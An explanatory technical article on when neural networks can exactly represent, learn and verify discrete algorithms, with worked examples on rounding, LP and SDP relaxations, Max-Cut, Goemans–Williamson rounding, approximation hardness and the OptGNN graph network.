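# When gradient-trained networks can and cannot represent exact discrete algorithms

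## Exactness, relaxation and rounding

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, passes each sum through a simple function whose graph bends or curves, and feeds the results to the next layer. The most common such function is the ReLU, max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A network made of ReLUs is piecewise linear, meaning that its graph consists of flat pieces joined at creases. Engineers set the weights by gradient descent. They choose a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on some examples. Then they work out which small change to the weights would lower the loss fastest, make that change, and repeat many thousands of times. This method depends on the loss changing gradually as the weights change.

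Algorithms for sorting a list, adding two numbers or filling in a Sudoku grid act on symbols in definite steps, and a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. An exact algorithm gives the correct discrete output on every valid input. Researchers have trained networks on all of these tasks, often with very high scores. A network with a high score may compute the algorithm exactly, or it may only match the algorithm's output on nearly all inputs, and the difference affects what researchers can prove about the network.

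### Right on average and right every time

Machine learning normally aims at a small average error. Training tries to lower E[ℓ(Z, θ)], the expected loss of a network with weights θ on an example Z from some distribution. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the goal of exact learning, a notion taken from Dana Angluin's 1988 work. Exact learning replaces the average over inputs with a supremum, so the loss depends only on the worst input. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right one 0, a single wrong answer makes the exact loss 1. This worst-case loss is also the expected loss under the least favourable distribution of inputs, so an exact learner does well on all distributions.

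Their best example compares two whole numbers of m bits each. One function outputs 1 when the left number is greater than or equal to the right one, and the other outputs 1 only when it is strictly greater. The two functions disagree only when the numbers are equal, which happens for one random pair in 2^m. With 32-bit numbers that is about one pair in 4.3 billion, so a network that learned the wrong function would still score above 99.9999999 per cent on random tests. György and colleagues prove that with fewer than 1/(2p) random examples, where p is the chance that two candidate functions disagree, every learner has at least a one in four chance of failing on one of the candidates. For 32-bit numbers, that bound is about two billion examples. It holds even though the uniform distribution includes every pair. Equal numbers are also far more common in a ledger than in a uniform sample.

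György and colleagues' second theorem concerns learners with symmetries, and it applies even when the learner has to get only the target function right, rather than both functions. A standard multilayer network trained by gradient descent has no built-in preference among the orderings of its input bits, and with the usual kind of initialisation it has none between the labels 0 and 1. Such a learner needs evidence that separates the target from the versions of it produced by reordering the input bits or swapping the labels, and this evidence is again exponentially rare.

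Choosing the examples can greatly reduce the number needed. A maximum-margin classifier places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. For any linear rule on d input bits, including both comparisons, there is a set of at most 2d + 2 examples from which this classifier recovers the rule exactly. For a pair of 32-bit numbers, that is at most 130 examples instead of two billion. However, the set depends on both the rule and the learner, and György and colleagues expect a multilayer network to do very badly with the same 130.

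Their broader conclusion, that the field should make exactness its explicit goal, is more open to dispute. Some of their evidence consists of language models failing at easy deductions. They grant that newer models often fix such failures, and that ever-larger training runs might reach exactness, or something close enough for most purposes. Another option is to let a network only propose steps and have conventional software check them, so that bad learning slows the system down but never makes its results incorrect. That works when the inputs are already symbolic, as in games and formal mathematics. None of this affects the theorems, which concern what random examples can establish. Every learner, however large, faces the limit on telling two candidate functions apart, but the limit on learning one particular function applies only to learners with the symmetries described above.

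### Three separate questions

People who claim that a network "can do" addition or sorting often conflate three questions: whether a network of reasonable size can represent the algorithm, meaning that some setting of the weights computes it; whether gradient descent finds such a setting; and whether someone can read the algorithm out of the trained weights and check it.

Gradient descent may fail to learn a function even when a network can represent it. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) gives an example: networks of linear size can compute parity (whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones in chosen positions), but gradient descent cannot learn the class of such networks in polynomially many steps. *On (not) learning the Möbius function* (2026) similarly distinguishes between sources of error. Networks can approximate a large class of functions,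 and the number of examples they need grows only polynomially with their size, so the main source of error is optimisation, meaning that training fails to reach the low loss that some setting of the weights would give.

*Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues, 2026) points out that many published results prove suitable weights exist without guaranteeing that ordinary training will find them. Work that also proves a trained result correct is rare, and it treats representation, training and verification as separate stages. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) first prove that their model can represent every controller of a certain kind. They then train it by gradient descent, extract a discrete controller from the weights, and prove the extracted controller correct. Their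 proofs for the trained network itself need further assumptions, which they support with tests.

### Steps, ramps and margins

Some inexactness comes from the network's continuity rather than from training. Every ReLU network is continuous, so one that outputs 0 at one point and 1 at another must also output every value in between, including 0.5. It therefore cannot exactly represent the step function that is 0 below ½ and 1 from ½ upwards. Larger weights make the network's slope steeper and narrow the interval where it is wrong, but no finite weights remove that interval.

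The difficulty disappears when inputs are separated, because the network's output can rise from 0 to 1 in the gap between them. Let z be a whole number and consider ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z). This is 0 when z is −1 or less and 1 when z is 0 or more. At z = 5, for example, it is 6 − 5 = 1. The function rises gradually only between −1 and 0, where there are no whole numbers, so it is an exact step on whole numbers. Now let z be the left number minus the right number, which is a weighted sum of their bits. Two ReLUs then compute "greater than or equal to", the same function that takes two billion random examples to tell from its neighbour. They compute it exactly for numbers of any length, provided the arithmetic has enough digits to hold the weights.

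Given a corrupted difference of −0.3, the same network returns 0.7, which is neither answer. In practice, a final step usually corrects such errors by applying a threshold or an argmax, which picks the option with the highest score. Suppose the network computes each option's score to within an error ε, and let the margin γ be the gap between the highest correct score and the next highest. In the worst case, the winner's score falls by ε and its nearest rival's rises by ε, so the winner stays ahead whenever 2ε < γ. For example, if the correct scores are 3 and 2, an error of 0.4 gives at worst 2.6 and 2.4, which preserves the right choice, while an error of 0.6 can give 2.4 and 2.6, which reverses it.

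A network's outputs can be exact even when every number inside it is approximate. For example, a softmax, which turns scores into positive weights that sum to one, never produces a true 0 or 1 from finite scores, but Papazov and colleagues obtain exact controllers from softmax models by taking the argmax of each set of probabilities. The argument that the outputs are exact requires the largest error over all inputs to stay below half the smallest margin over all inputs, and tests on random samples don't estimate either of these extremes.

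When a network runs the same step many times, it also matters where the rounding happens. If every step adds an error of up to 0.01 and nothing removes it, the total can reach 0.5 after fifty steps, which is the distance between a bit and the threshold. Applying a threshold after each step resets the bits, so the error doesn't build up however many steps the network runs. Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues tested this on a graph neural network, in which each node of a graph repeatedly updates its state from its neighbours' states. The network had to pass a three-bit message to the one node that lacked it, on fully connected graphs of 3 to 15 nodes. When each node applied a step function to its output before exchanging messages, the network delivered every message at every size. When they removed the step function, or applied it only after adding the messages together, accuracy fell as the graphs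 grew, because small negative values from many neighbours could add up to enough to flip a bit. Their theorem guarantees exact execution with a probability as close to one as desired, but it applies to infinitely wide networks averaged in ensembles, which can need thousands of members even for small settings.

### Linear programs and the integrality gap

Thresholds and argmaxes are simple cases of rounding, which is any rule that turns a continuous solution, output or weight into a discrete one. Optimisation researchers have studied rounding for decades and have a precise way to measure the loss it causes.

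The vertex cover problem is to choose as few nodes of a graph as possible so that every edge has at least one chosen endpoint. A triangle needs two nodes, because a single node leaves the opposite edge uncovered. The algebraic version gives each node a variable that is 1 if the node is chosen and 0 if not, requires xᵤ + xᵥ ≥ 1 for every edge, and minimises the sum of the variables. With the variables restricted to 0 and 1, the problem is NP-hard, so nobody expects a fast method that solves every case. If the variables may take any value between 0 and 1, it becomes a linear program (LP), which optimises a linear function under linear inequalities. Computers solve even very large LPs efficiently. This LP is a relaxation of the original problem because it allows continuous values and still contains every discrete solution.

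On the triangle, adding the three edge constraints gives 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) ≥ 3, so the sum is at least 1.5, and setting every variable to ½ achieves it. The LP's optimal value is therefore 1.5, while the smallest real cover has two nodes. The fractional solution is not a cover, but its value gives a lower bound. Every real cover satisfies the LP's constraints, so it must contain at least 1.5 nodes, and therefore at least two, since it contains only whole nodes. This bound provides a certificate, a checkable proof, that a cover of size two is the best possible.

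The ratio of 2 to 1.5 is 4/3, and it can be higher on larger graphs. If all n nodes are joined to one another, the LP's value is n/2 while a real cover needs n − 1 nodes, so the ratio approaches 2 as n grows. A simple rounding rule shows that the ratio never exceeds 2. The rule chooses every node whose variable is at least ½. Each edge has at least one chosen endpoint because its two variables sum to at least 1, so the chosen nodes form a cover. Rounding a chosen variable up to 1 at most doubles it, so the cover's size is at most twice the LP's value. The worst-case ratio, which is 2 for vertex cover, is called the integrality gap of the relaxation. The rounding rule can choose more nodes than necessary. On the triangle, it chooses all three nodes when two would be enough.

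Some linear programs have the same optimal value as the discrete problems they relax. Lecture notes from Princeton University give the example of the assignment problem, in which each job goes to one factory. Solving the linear program gives only zeros and ones, even though its constraints allow fractions. This solution must be the best discrete one, because it is at least as good as every solution in a larger set that includes all the discrete ones. The notes add that one should not expect this for NP-hard problems.

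Semidefinite programs (SDPs) extend the idea to unknowns that are vectors, with an objective and constraints that are linear in the vectors' inner products. They are also tractable and can give tighter relaxations than LPs. *Solving Max-Cut to Global Optimality via Feasibility-Preserving Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes the SDP as the standard relaxation for Max-Cut, the problem of splitting a graph's nodes into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them.

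### A relaxation with no gap

Max-Cut also has a different kind of relaxation. Each node v gets a number xᵥ between 0 and 1, which is the probability that v goes into the first group, independently of the other nodes. An edge between u and v is then cut with probability xᵤ(1 − xᵥ) + xᵥ(1 − xᵤ), and the sum of this over all edges is the expected size of the cut. Mathematicians call this sum the multilinear extension of the cut function because it is linear in each variable when the others are fixed. When every xᵥ is 0 or 1, it equals the size of the actual cut.

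Its maximum over the whole cube equals the value of the best cut. *Smoothing Binary Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves this for minimisation. The value at any interior point is a weighted average of the values at the corners, so it cannot be higher than the highest corner value or lower than the lowest.

The method of conditional expectations can also move an interior point to a corner without worsening the expected objective. Karalias and Loukas (2020), in *Erdős Goes Neural*, explain it with Max-Cut. The method visits the nodes one at a time, computes the expected cut with the node fixed in each of the two groups, and keeps the choice with the larger value. The current expectation is a weighted average of those two values, so the larger one is at least as high and the expectation never falls. On a triangle with nodes A, B and C, starting from (½, ½, ½), each edge has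 an even chance of being cut, so the expected cut is 1.5.

| Node | Expected cut if set to 1 | Expected cut if set to 0 | Choice | New point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | (1, ½, ½) |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0 | (1, 0, ½) |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 | (1, 0, 1) |

The result is an actual cut of 2, the maximum for a triangle. The vertex cover rule, which rounds every value of ½ or more to 1, would have put all three nodes in one group and cut no edges.

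Both triangles began at (½, ½, ½) with a value of 1.5. For vertex cover, this is a lower bound that no actual cover attains, whereas for Max-Cut, rounding is sure to produce a cut of at least 1.5. Karalias and Loukas base a learning method on the second kind of guarantee. They train a graph neural network to output a probability for each node, using an expected cost as the loss, and then fix the nodes one by one without making the expected cost worse.

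### What the missing gap costs

Max-Cut is NP-hard, so a relaxation of it with no gap is still hard to optimise. The difficulty comes from the shape of the function. An LP is convex, so any local optimum is also a global optimum. The multilinear extension is generally not convex, and gradient methods can stall on it.

Gradient ascent never moves if it starts at the centre, where every xᵥ = ½. *Practical and Parallelizable Algorithms for Non-Monotone Submodular Maximization with Size Constraint* (2020) gives the gradient of the extension at node u as the sum of 1 − 2xᵥ over u's neighbours v, and at the centre every term is zero, whatever the graph. A small random perturbation lets it move, but it may then climb to a poor 0/1 labelling. Consider the graph formed by the eight corners and twelve edges of a cube. Label the bottom four corners 0, 1, 0, 1 in turn and give each top corner the label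 of the one below it. The four vertical edges join equal labels and the other eight are in the cut. Every node has two neighbours in the other group and one in its own, so moving any single node loses an edge. The gradient therefore keeps every variable at its current value, even though a checkerboard labelling would cut all twelve edges.

Making a relaxation convex can open a gap between its minimum and the true discrete optimum, as a construction by Liu and colleagues shows. They write Max-Cut as a minimisation of the negative cut and add a term y(xᵥ² − xᵥ) for each node. The term is zero at 0 and 1, so the function keeps its value at every corner, but a positive y lowers it in between. On the triangle, y = 1 is the smallest value that makes the function convex. Its minimum is then at the centre, where it equals −1.5 − 3 × ¼ = −2.25, corresponding to a cut of 2.25 when the true maximum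 is 2. At y = 0 there is no gap, but the function is not convex. The semidefinite relaxation (SDP) also gives 2.25, and Liu and colleagues note that for quadratic problems the tightest convex function in their family corresponds to the SDP.

Their algorithm starts with a large y and lowers it as it runs, so the search begins on a convex function and ends at a corner. On a 10,000-node test graph, this raised the cut from 5,714, when y started at zero, to 6,906. On a 20,000-node graph, it raised the cut from 11,338 to 13,852. They credit the convex start, though in both cases starting at y = 2, where the function is not yet fully convex, already gave most of the gain. They prove that the method reaches a corner but don't claim that it is the best one. Given three minutes, the commercial solver Gurobi found larger cuts on three of the five biggest graphs, including a cut of 6,990 on the 10,000-node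 graph.

### When rounding loses nothing

Problems other than Max-Cut also allow lossless rounding. *Unsupervised Learning for Combinatorial Optimization with Principled Objective Relaxation* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) shows that, for minimisation, it is enough for the relaxed objective to be entry-wise concave. This means that when one variable moves and the others stay fixed, the graph of the objective lies on or above the straight line between its two ends. At least one end is then no higher than the current value, so fixing the variables one at a time at the lower end never raises the objective. Entry-wise concavity is much weaker than ordinary concavity, which must hold in every direction and not only along each variable. The multilinear extension satisfies the condition with equality because it is linear in each variable.

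Constraints enter the loss as a penalty β, which is larger than the cost of any permitted solution. Suppose the costs are non-negative, the relaxed cost and the relaxed constraint are both entry-wise concave, and the network's loss on an instance is below β. Then rounding yields a solution that obeys the constraints and costs less than that loss. This does not guarantee that training will bring the loss below β. The rounding is "lossless" only relative to the fractional solution it starts from, so the rounded solution may not be optimal.

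A smooth function can give the right values at the corners and still be a poor relaxation. *Concave Roofs and Downward Recovery for DR-Submodular Polynomial Maximization* (2026) gives the counterexample t(1 − t), which is 0 at both ends and ¼ in the middle. Maximising it therefore yields a value that no rounding can keep, though minimising it causes no trouble because the function is concave. The multilinear extension of the same corner values is zero throughout. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of such behaviour between corners on the maximum clique problem, the search for the largest set of nodes that are all joined to one another. They took a sound relaxation and replaced each variable x with sin(9πx/2), which still gives 0 at 0 and 1 at 1 but oscillates in between. On graphs from Twitter, the average quality of the rounded solutions, relative to the best possible, fell from 0.926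 to 0.768.

Every function of binary variables has a multilinear extension, so in principle a suitable relaxation always exists. Its general form has a term for each of the 2ⁿ corners, which is impractical for large n. When the cost is a short polynomial, as in Max-Cut, one can instead get the extension by replacing every power of a variable with the variable itself. When the cost is unknown and a network has to learn it from data, the condition restricts what that network can express. In a circuit-design task, Wang and colleagues found that a simple entry-wise linear model predicted resource use too inaccurately to be worth ranking, and relied on a more flexible concave one. Hard limits on which items may be chosen together are also a difficulty if the rounding has to enforce them directly instead of through a penalty. According to *Multinoulli Extension* (2026), the known lossless schemes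 for rounding the multilinear extension in that setting depend heavily on submodularity, the property that an additional item adds less the more items one already has.

These guarantees all concern a network's output. Rounding the network itself means converting its trained continuous parts into discrete ones, which can change its accuracy. Researchers call this change the discretisation gap, and entry-wise concavity in the outputs does not limit it.

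## Max-Cut: a network that solves a semidefinite relaxation

The optimal value of the multilinear relaxation of Max-Cut equals the largest cut, but gradient methods can stall before reaching it. Computers can solve the semidefinite relaxation efficiently, though its optimal value can exceed the largest cut. A graph neural network can carry out the steps that solve the semidefinite relaxation. Complexity theorists now know the best worst-case guarantee that any fast algorithm for Max-Cut can have, including neural networks.

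### From signs to vectors

Each node i has a variable xᵢ, which is 1 if the node is in the first group and −1 if it is in the second. For an edge between i and j, the quantity ½(1 − xᵢxⱼ) is 1 if the endpoints are in different groups and 0 if they are in the same group. The goal of Max-Cut is to choose the signs that maximise the sum of this quantity over all edges.

The relaxation replaces each xᵢ with a unit vector vᵢ, and each product xᵢxⱼ with the inner product vᵢ·vⱼ, which is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. An edge now contributes 1 when its two vectors point in opposite directions, ½ when they are at right angles and 0 when they coincide. Every cut can still be represented by vectors along a single line, so the best value over vectors is at least the size of the best cut.

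On a triangle, the three vectors cannot all be opposite to one another, and the best arrangement spaces them 120° apart. Each inner product is then −½, each edge contributes ¾, and the total is 2.25. This is the maximum because the squared length of v₁ + v₂ + v₃, which equals 3 plus twice the sum of the three inner products, cannot be negative, so the inner products sum to at least −1.5.

On a ring of five nodes, the best arrangement places each vector 144° from the one before. Each edge contributes about 0.905, for a total of 4.52. The largest cut has four edges, because a walk around an odd ring cannot change sides at every step and end on the side where it began.

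### Rounding with a random hyperplane

In 1995, Michel Goemans and David Williamson published the standard way to turn these vectors back into a cut. Their algorithm picks a random hyperplane through the origin (in two dimensions, a random line) and puts the nodes whose vectors lie on one side in one group and the rest in the other. If the angle between two vectors is θ, the hyperplane separates them with probability θ/180°.

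For the triangle, that is 120/180 = ⅔ per edge, so the expected cut is 2. For the five-node ring, it is 144/180 = 0.8 per edge, so the expected cut is 4. Both averages equal the largest possible cut, so the algorithm finds a best cut every time, apart from ties of probability zero. The relaxation overestimates the optimum in both cases, but its bound still proves these cuts optimal. A cut has a whole number of edges, so the ring's bound of 4.52 means that no cut can exceed 4.

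The general guarantee comes from comparing the probability that the hyperplane separates an edge's ends with the edge's contribution to the relaxation. When the vectors at the two ends are 90° apart, both are ½. The ratio of probability to contribution is 0.889 at 120° and 0.884 at 144°. Its minimum, about 0.878, occurs near 134°, where the probability is 0.742 and the contribution is 0.845. Adding up the edges shows that the expected cut is at least 0.878 times the relaxation's value at these vectors. If the vectors are optimal, the expected cut is also at least 0.878 times the largest cut.

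Some graphs have a gap as wide as this ratio allows. *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (Buhai, Ghoshal and colleagues, 2026) constructs graphs on which the relaxation's value approaches 0.845 of the edges while the largest cut approaches 0.742. The rounded cut is nearly optimal on these graphs, because rounding keeps 0.878 of the relaxation's value and no cut can keep noticeably more. The integrality gap, which measures the slack in the relaxation's bound, therefore doesn't by itself show how far the rounded cut is from the largest one.

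### Why no fast algorithm does better

On other graphs the rounded cut falls short of the maximum. In 2007 Khot, Kindler, Mossel and O'Donnell showed that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better ratio than 0.878 if the Unique Games Conjecture is true. Prasad Raghavendra extended this in 2008 to every constraint satisfaction problem. In such a problem, each variable takes one of finitely many values, each constraint involves a few variables, and the aim is to satisfy as many constraints as possible.

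Raghavendra's theorem concerns one canonical SDP. This SDP gives each constraint a probability distribution over the values of its variables, and it uses inner products of vectors to make these distributions agree on each variable and each pair of variables. If the conjecture holds and P ≠ NP, the SDP's integrality gap is the best ratio that any polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee. A generic rounding method comes arbitrarily close to that ratio. The theorem doesn't give the ratio's value, and the generic method is far from practical because it searches a large family of rounding procedures.

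Subhash Khot proposed the conjecture in 2002. It concerns constraints on pairs of variables in which the value of either variable determines the value of the other. Max-Cut is the case with two values. If some assignment satisfies every constraint, it is easy to find by guessing one variable's value and following the constraints outwards. Khot conjectured that the problem becomes very hard once a few constraints may fail. For example, with enough possible values per variable, it should be NP-hard to distinguish instances where 99 per cent of the constraints can hold together from instances where at most 1 per cent can.

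OpenAI proved the conjecture in *The Unique Games Theorem*, a manuscript dated September 23, 2026, and released on October 6 with the other results announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. According to the abstract in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index to the release, the manuscript gives a polynomial-time reduction from 3SAT, the standard NP-complete problem, for every such pair of percentages. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, points to a certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. Raghavendra's theorem now depends only on P ≠ NP.

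Two more manuscripts in the release prove specific limits on approximation without relying on the conjecture. One proves that approximating Max-Cut within any fixed factor above the Goemans–Williamson constant is NP-hard. The other proves that approximating vertex cover within any factor below 2 is NP-hard, so the simple rule of choosing every node whose variable is at least ½ has the best possible guarantee.

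P ≠ NP remains an assumption, and Fortnow notes in *Open No More* (2026) that none of these results brings it closer to being settled. The assumption also rules out only polynomial-time algorithms. The stronger exponential-time hypothesis was that solving 3SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c > 0. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with an algorithm whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. This algorithm is still far slower than polynomial time, so the limits on approximation stand.

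For MAX SAT, the limit is lower than researchers had hoped. Each constraint in this problem is a clause, a list of variables or negated variables of which at least one must be true. A random assignment satisfies a three-variable clause with probability 7/8, and Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing an approximation ratio above 7/8 for such clauses is NP-hard. Researchers did not know whether a polynomial-time algorithm could reach 7/8 when clauses of all lengths are allowed. In December 2026, Brakensiek, Huang and colleagues showed in *No polynomial-time 7/8-approximation algorithm for MAX SAT, assuming UGC and P≠NP* that the canonical SDP falls short of 7/8 (0.875), with a ratio under 0.8742 for clauses of up to five variables and under 0.8734 for up to nine. The best rigorously proven guarantee is 0.7968, so the exact limit is still unknown.

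Their constructions extend an older one by Halperin and Zwick, which shows where the gap comes from. It uses clauses with a total weight of 59. The relaxation reaches a value of at least 55.10, but with many variables no assignment satisfies clauses weighing more than about 48.25 in total, a ratio of 0.8756. Each four-variable clause has a distribution over assignments to its variables that always satisfies it, and these distributions agree on any variable or pair of variables they share, but no mixture of assignments to all the variables produces every one of them.

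On graphs where no node has more than d neighbours, Buhai and colleagues improve on the 0.878 approximation ratio for Max-Cut by an amount of order 1/(d log d), and they prove that this gain is the best possible up to logarithmic factors. Their only change to hyperplane rounding is to shift each node's projection by a small multiple of a weighted average over the node's neighbours before taking the sign. A layer of a graph neural network computes the same kind of average.

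### Gradient steps as network layers

Yau, Karalias and colleagues (2023), in *Are Graph Neural Networks Optimal Approximation Algorithms?*, noticed that a common method for solving the relaxation already has the form of a graph neural network. The method is projected gradient descent on the vectors. To raise the total over edges, each vector should move away from the sum of its neighbours' vectors, and the method then rescales it to length 1:

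vᵢ ← normalise(vᵢ − η Σⱼ vⱼ)

The sum runs over the neighbours j of node i, and η is the step size. If two joined nodes have vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) and η = 1, the first becomes (1, −1) and the second (−1, 1) before rescaling. A single step therefore makes the perpendicular vectors point in opposite directions and raises the edge's contribution from ½ to 1. Each node needs only its own vector and those of its neighbours, which a message-passing layer provides.

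This problem is not convex in the vectors, but with enough dimensions every local optimum is approximately a global one. The extra dimensions help, for example, on the graph formed by a cube's corners and edges, where gradient ascent on the multilinear extension got stuck at a labelling that cut eight of the twelve edges. Suppose xᵢ = ±1 is node i's label in that labelling, cᵢ = ±1 is its label in the checkerboard, which cuts all twelve edges, and the node's vector is (xᵢ cos φ, cᵢ sin φ). As φ goes from 0° to 90°, the eight edges already in the cut keep opposite vectors, while each of the other four contributes sin²φ. The total is 8 + 4 sin²φ, which rises steadily from 8 to 12, so a slight push into the second dimension is enough to start the ascent.

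Yau and colleagues turn the solver into a network, OptGNN, by making the fixed update learnable. Layer t stacks vᵢ on top of the sum of its neighbours' vectors, multiplies the result by an r × 2r matrix Mₜ, where r is the dimension of the vectors, and rescales as before. If the left half of Mₜ is the identity matrix and the right half is −η times the identity, the layer performs exactly the gradient step above. OptGNN can therefore represent the solver, and training may find better matrices.

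The vectors start at random, which is essential: on a five-node ring, nodes that began with identical vectors would receive identical updates for ever and cut nothing. The training loss is the relaxation's own objective, so Yau and colleagues need no solved examples. After the last layer they try several random hyperplanes and keep the best cut. For other constraint satisfaction problems, the neighbour sum becomes the gradient of the canonical SDP's objective plus a penalty for violated constraints. (SATNet, a network for learning the rules of Sudoku, reverses the roles, with a fixed SDP solver and learned clauses.)

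### Depth and learnability

Yau and colleagues' main theorem shows that, with suitable weights, OptGNN comes within ε of the canonical SDP's optimum using on the order of ε⁻⁴Φ⁴ layers. Here Φ is the size of the problem's description, which grows in proportion to the number of constraints. Because this depth is polynomial, adding Raghavendra's rounding gives a network with the best worst-case guarantee available. But with Φ at 1,000 and an error of 0.1, the formula gives 10¹⁶ layers, ignoring any constant factor. The networks in their experiments run in a fraction of a second, so they must be far shallower. They also use fewer dimensions than the theorem requires, and with few dimensions the vector problem is NP-hard.

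Depth must grow to some extent, because after T layers a node's output depends only on nodes within T steps of it. Cutting every edge of a long ring with an even number of nodes requires the nodes to alternate sides all the way around, and a few layers can't carry enough information to keep distant parts of the ring consistent. Yau and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by David Gamarnik that proves similar limits for constant-depth graph networks on problems including Max-Cut and vertex cover.

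A separate lemma shows that if the weights have the lowest possible loss on a training set of order ε⁻⁴Φ⁶ problems, times a logarithmic factor, then with high probability their average loss on new problems from the same distribution is within ε of the training loss. The lemma assumes these weights are given and doesn't show that gradient descent finds them. Yau and colleagues say that it cannot explain why training works in practice. The guarantee also covers only the average loss over one distribution, so even the best weights could do badly on rare graphs.

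Training can therefore move the weights away from the gradient step and lose the worst-case guarantee. But the edge-by-edge argument for 0.878 applies to any unit vectors, so the expected cut is still at least 0.878 times the value of the vectors OptGNN produces for Max-Cut. Anyone can compute this value for a given graph, and it will be low if training has gone badly.

### Performance against conventional solvers

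On Max-Cut, Yau and colleagues compared OptGNN with the Gurobi solver under short time limits. The average cut sizes on four of their eight datasets were:

| Graphs | OptGNN | OptGNN's time | Gurobi, 0.1 s | Gurobi, 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős–Rényi random graphs, 400–500 nodes | 16,387 | 0.225 s | 16,477 | 16,492 |
| Barabási–Albert random graphs, 400–500 nodes | 2,198 | 0.066 s | 2,208 | 2,208 |
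| COLLAB | 2,622 | 0.022 s | 2,624 | 2,625 |
| REDDIT-M-5K | 786.1 | 0.133 s | 785.4 | 787.5 |

OptGNN came within 1 per cent of Gurobi's one-second result on all eight datasets but never matched it. It beat Gurobi's 0.1-second result only on the two Reddit datasets, and by less than one edge on average. It also beat a greedy algorithm by a wide margin, but that algorithm was a weak baseline. Its cuts were between 51 and 63 per cent of the size of Gurobi's, and a random split achieves at least half of the best cut on average. On the standard GSET benchmark graphs, OptGNN found larger cuts than the Goemans–Williamson algorithm, but smaller ones than ANYCSP, another neural method.

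The comparison on satisfiability is less favorable to OptGNN. Yau and colleagues generated random formulas with 100 variables and three variables per clause. With 400 clauses, OptGNN left an average of 4.46 unsatisfied. Plain gradient descent on the same objective left 6.85 and took 6.8 seconds instead of 0.01, so the learned matrices clearly helped. A conventional low-rank SDP solver left 12.38. But WalkSAT, a classic local search that repeatedly flips variables in unsatisfied clauses, left 0.94, also in 0.01 seconds. With 100 restarts it left 0.14, so it satisfied most of the formulas completely. At 430 clauses, OptGNN left 5.84 and WalkSAT with restarts left 0.68.

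WalkSAT's lead is consistent with the theory, because a worst-case guarantee is a weak requirement on instances like these. The optimal guarantee of 7/8 would allow 50 of the 400 clauses to go unsatisfied, and every method in the test did far better. The theorem about OptGNN concerns the hardest formulas, so it gives little reason to expect good results on random ones.

### Training with a guaranteed rounding

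Hyperplane rounding can lose some of the value the vectors achieved, and it ignores any further constraint on the solution, such as a fixed number of nodes in each group. *Geometric Algorithms for Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Constraints* (Karalias, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by building the rounding into training. The network outputs a weighted average of permitted solutions. A fixed procedure then splits this average into at most n + 1 permitted solutions with weights, where n is the number of variables.

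Suppose the task is to choose exactly two nodes of the path A–B–C so that as many edges as possible join a chosen node to an unchosen one. The network outputs (0.9, 0.6, 0.5), which adds up to two. This point is the weighted average of three choices: {A, B} with weight 0.5, {A, C} with weight 0.4 and {B, C} with weight 0.1. These choices cut one, two and one edges, so their weighted average is 1.4, and the network is trained to increase this average. At the end, a rounding step returns the best of the three choices, {A, C}, which cuts two edges. The best choice is never worse than the average, so rounding cannot lower the value, and every candidate satisfies the constraint.

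The method works for any constraint under which linear functions can be optimised quickly. Karalias and colleagues ran it on graphs with hundreds of thousands of nodes, where it often beat earlier neural methods. As with the earlier lossless schemes, the guarantee is relative to the network's own output, and training may still settle on a poor mixture.

### Certificates and exact search

A bound from above can show how close a cut is to the optimum. Every SDP has a companion problem, its dual, whose solutions provide such bounds. For Max-Cut, a dual solution assigns a number yᵢ to each node such that, for all real values of the variables,

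¼ Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)² ≤ Σ yᵢxᵢ²

where the left-hand sum runs over the edges. When every xᵢ is 1 or −1, the left side is the size of the cut and the right side is the sum of the yᵢ, so no cut can be larger than that sum. On the triangle, the sum of the squared differences is at most 3(x₁² + x₂² + x₃²), so yᵢ = ¾ works for every node and the bound is 2.25, the same as the relaxation's value. If a guess at the numbers violates the condition, raising them all by a large enough amount repairs it. A bad guess makes the bound looser but never false.

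Yau and colleagues compute an upper bound on the maximum cut by estimating the dual solution from OptGNN's output vectors and then accounting for the remaining error. On random graphs with 100 nodes and 1,000 edges, their bounds differed from the SDP bounds by about 20 edges and took 0.02 seconds to compute instead of 0.5. Such a graph has a cut of at least 500 edges, so the difference is at most about 4 per cent of the maximum cut. Bounds this close are useful for judging a heuristic, but proving a cut optimal requires a bound less than one edge above it.

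Branch and bound closes the remaining gap by search. The algorithm picks a node and splits the problem into two subproblems, one for each group the node could join, then splits those in the same way. It computes an upper bound for each subproblem. If the bound is less than one above the best cut found so far, the subproblem cannot contain a larger cut, so the algorithm discards it. For the five-node ring, the bound of 4.52 is less than 4 + 1, so the search ends before the first split.

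Computing these SDP bounds usually takes most of the running time. *Solving Max-Cut to Global Optimality via Feasibility-Preserving Graph Neural Networks* replaces the SDP solver with a network. The network predicts a dual solution, and a built-in correction makes it satisfy the dual's constraints, so every bound is valid even when the prediction is poor. The network also predicts vectors, which Goemans–Williamson rounding turns into cuts. It uses features for pairs of nodes rather than single nodes because ordinary message passing cannot distinguish enough cases to represent SDP solutions in general. In tests, it reduced the computation needed for bounds by a factor of up to 10.6 compared with Mosek, a leading commercial SDP solver.

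The strongest Max-Cut solvers use additional inequalities that this network omits. One family encodes the fact that a split separates at most two of the three pairs among any three nodes. On the triangle, that inequality alone lowers the bound from 2.25 to 2. The number of these inequalities grows with the cube of the number of nodes, so solvers add only some of them. The network's speed-up over Mosek doesn't show that it would be faster than these solvers.

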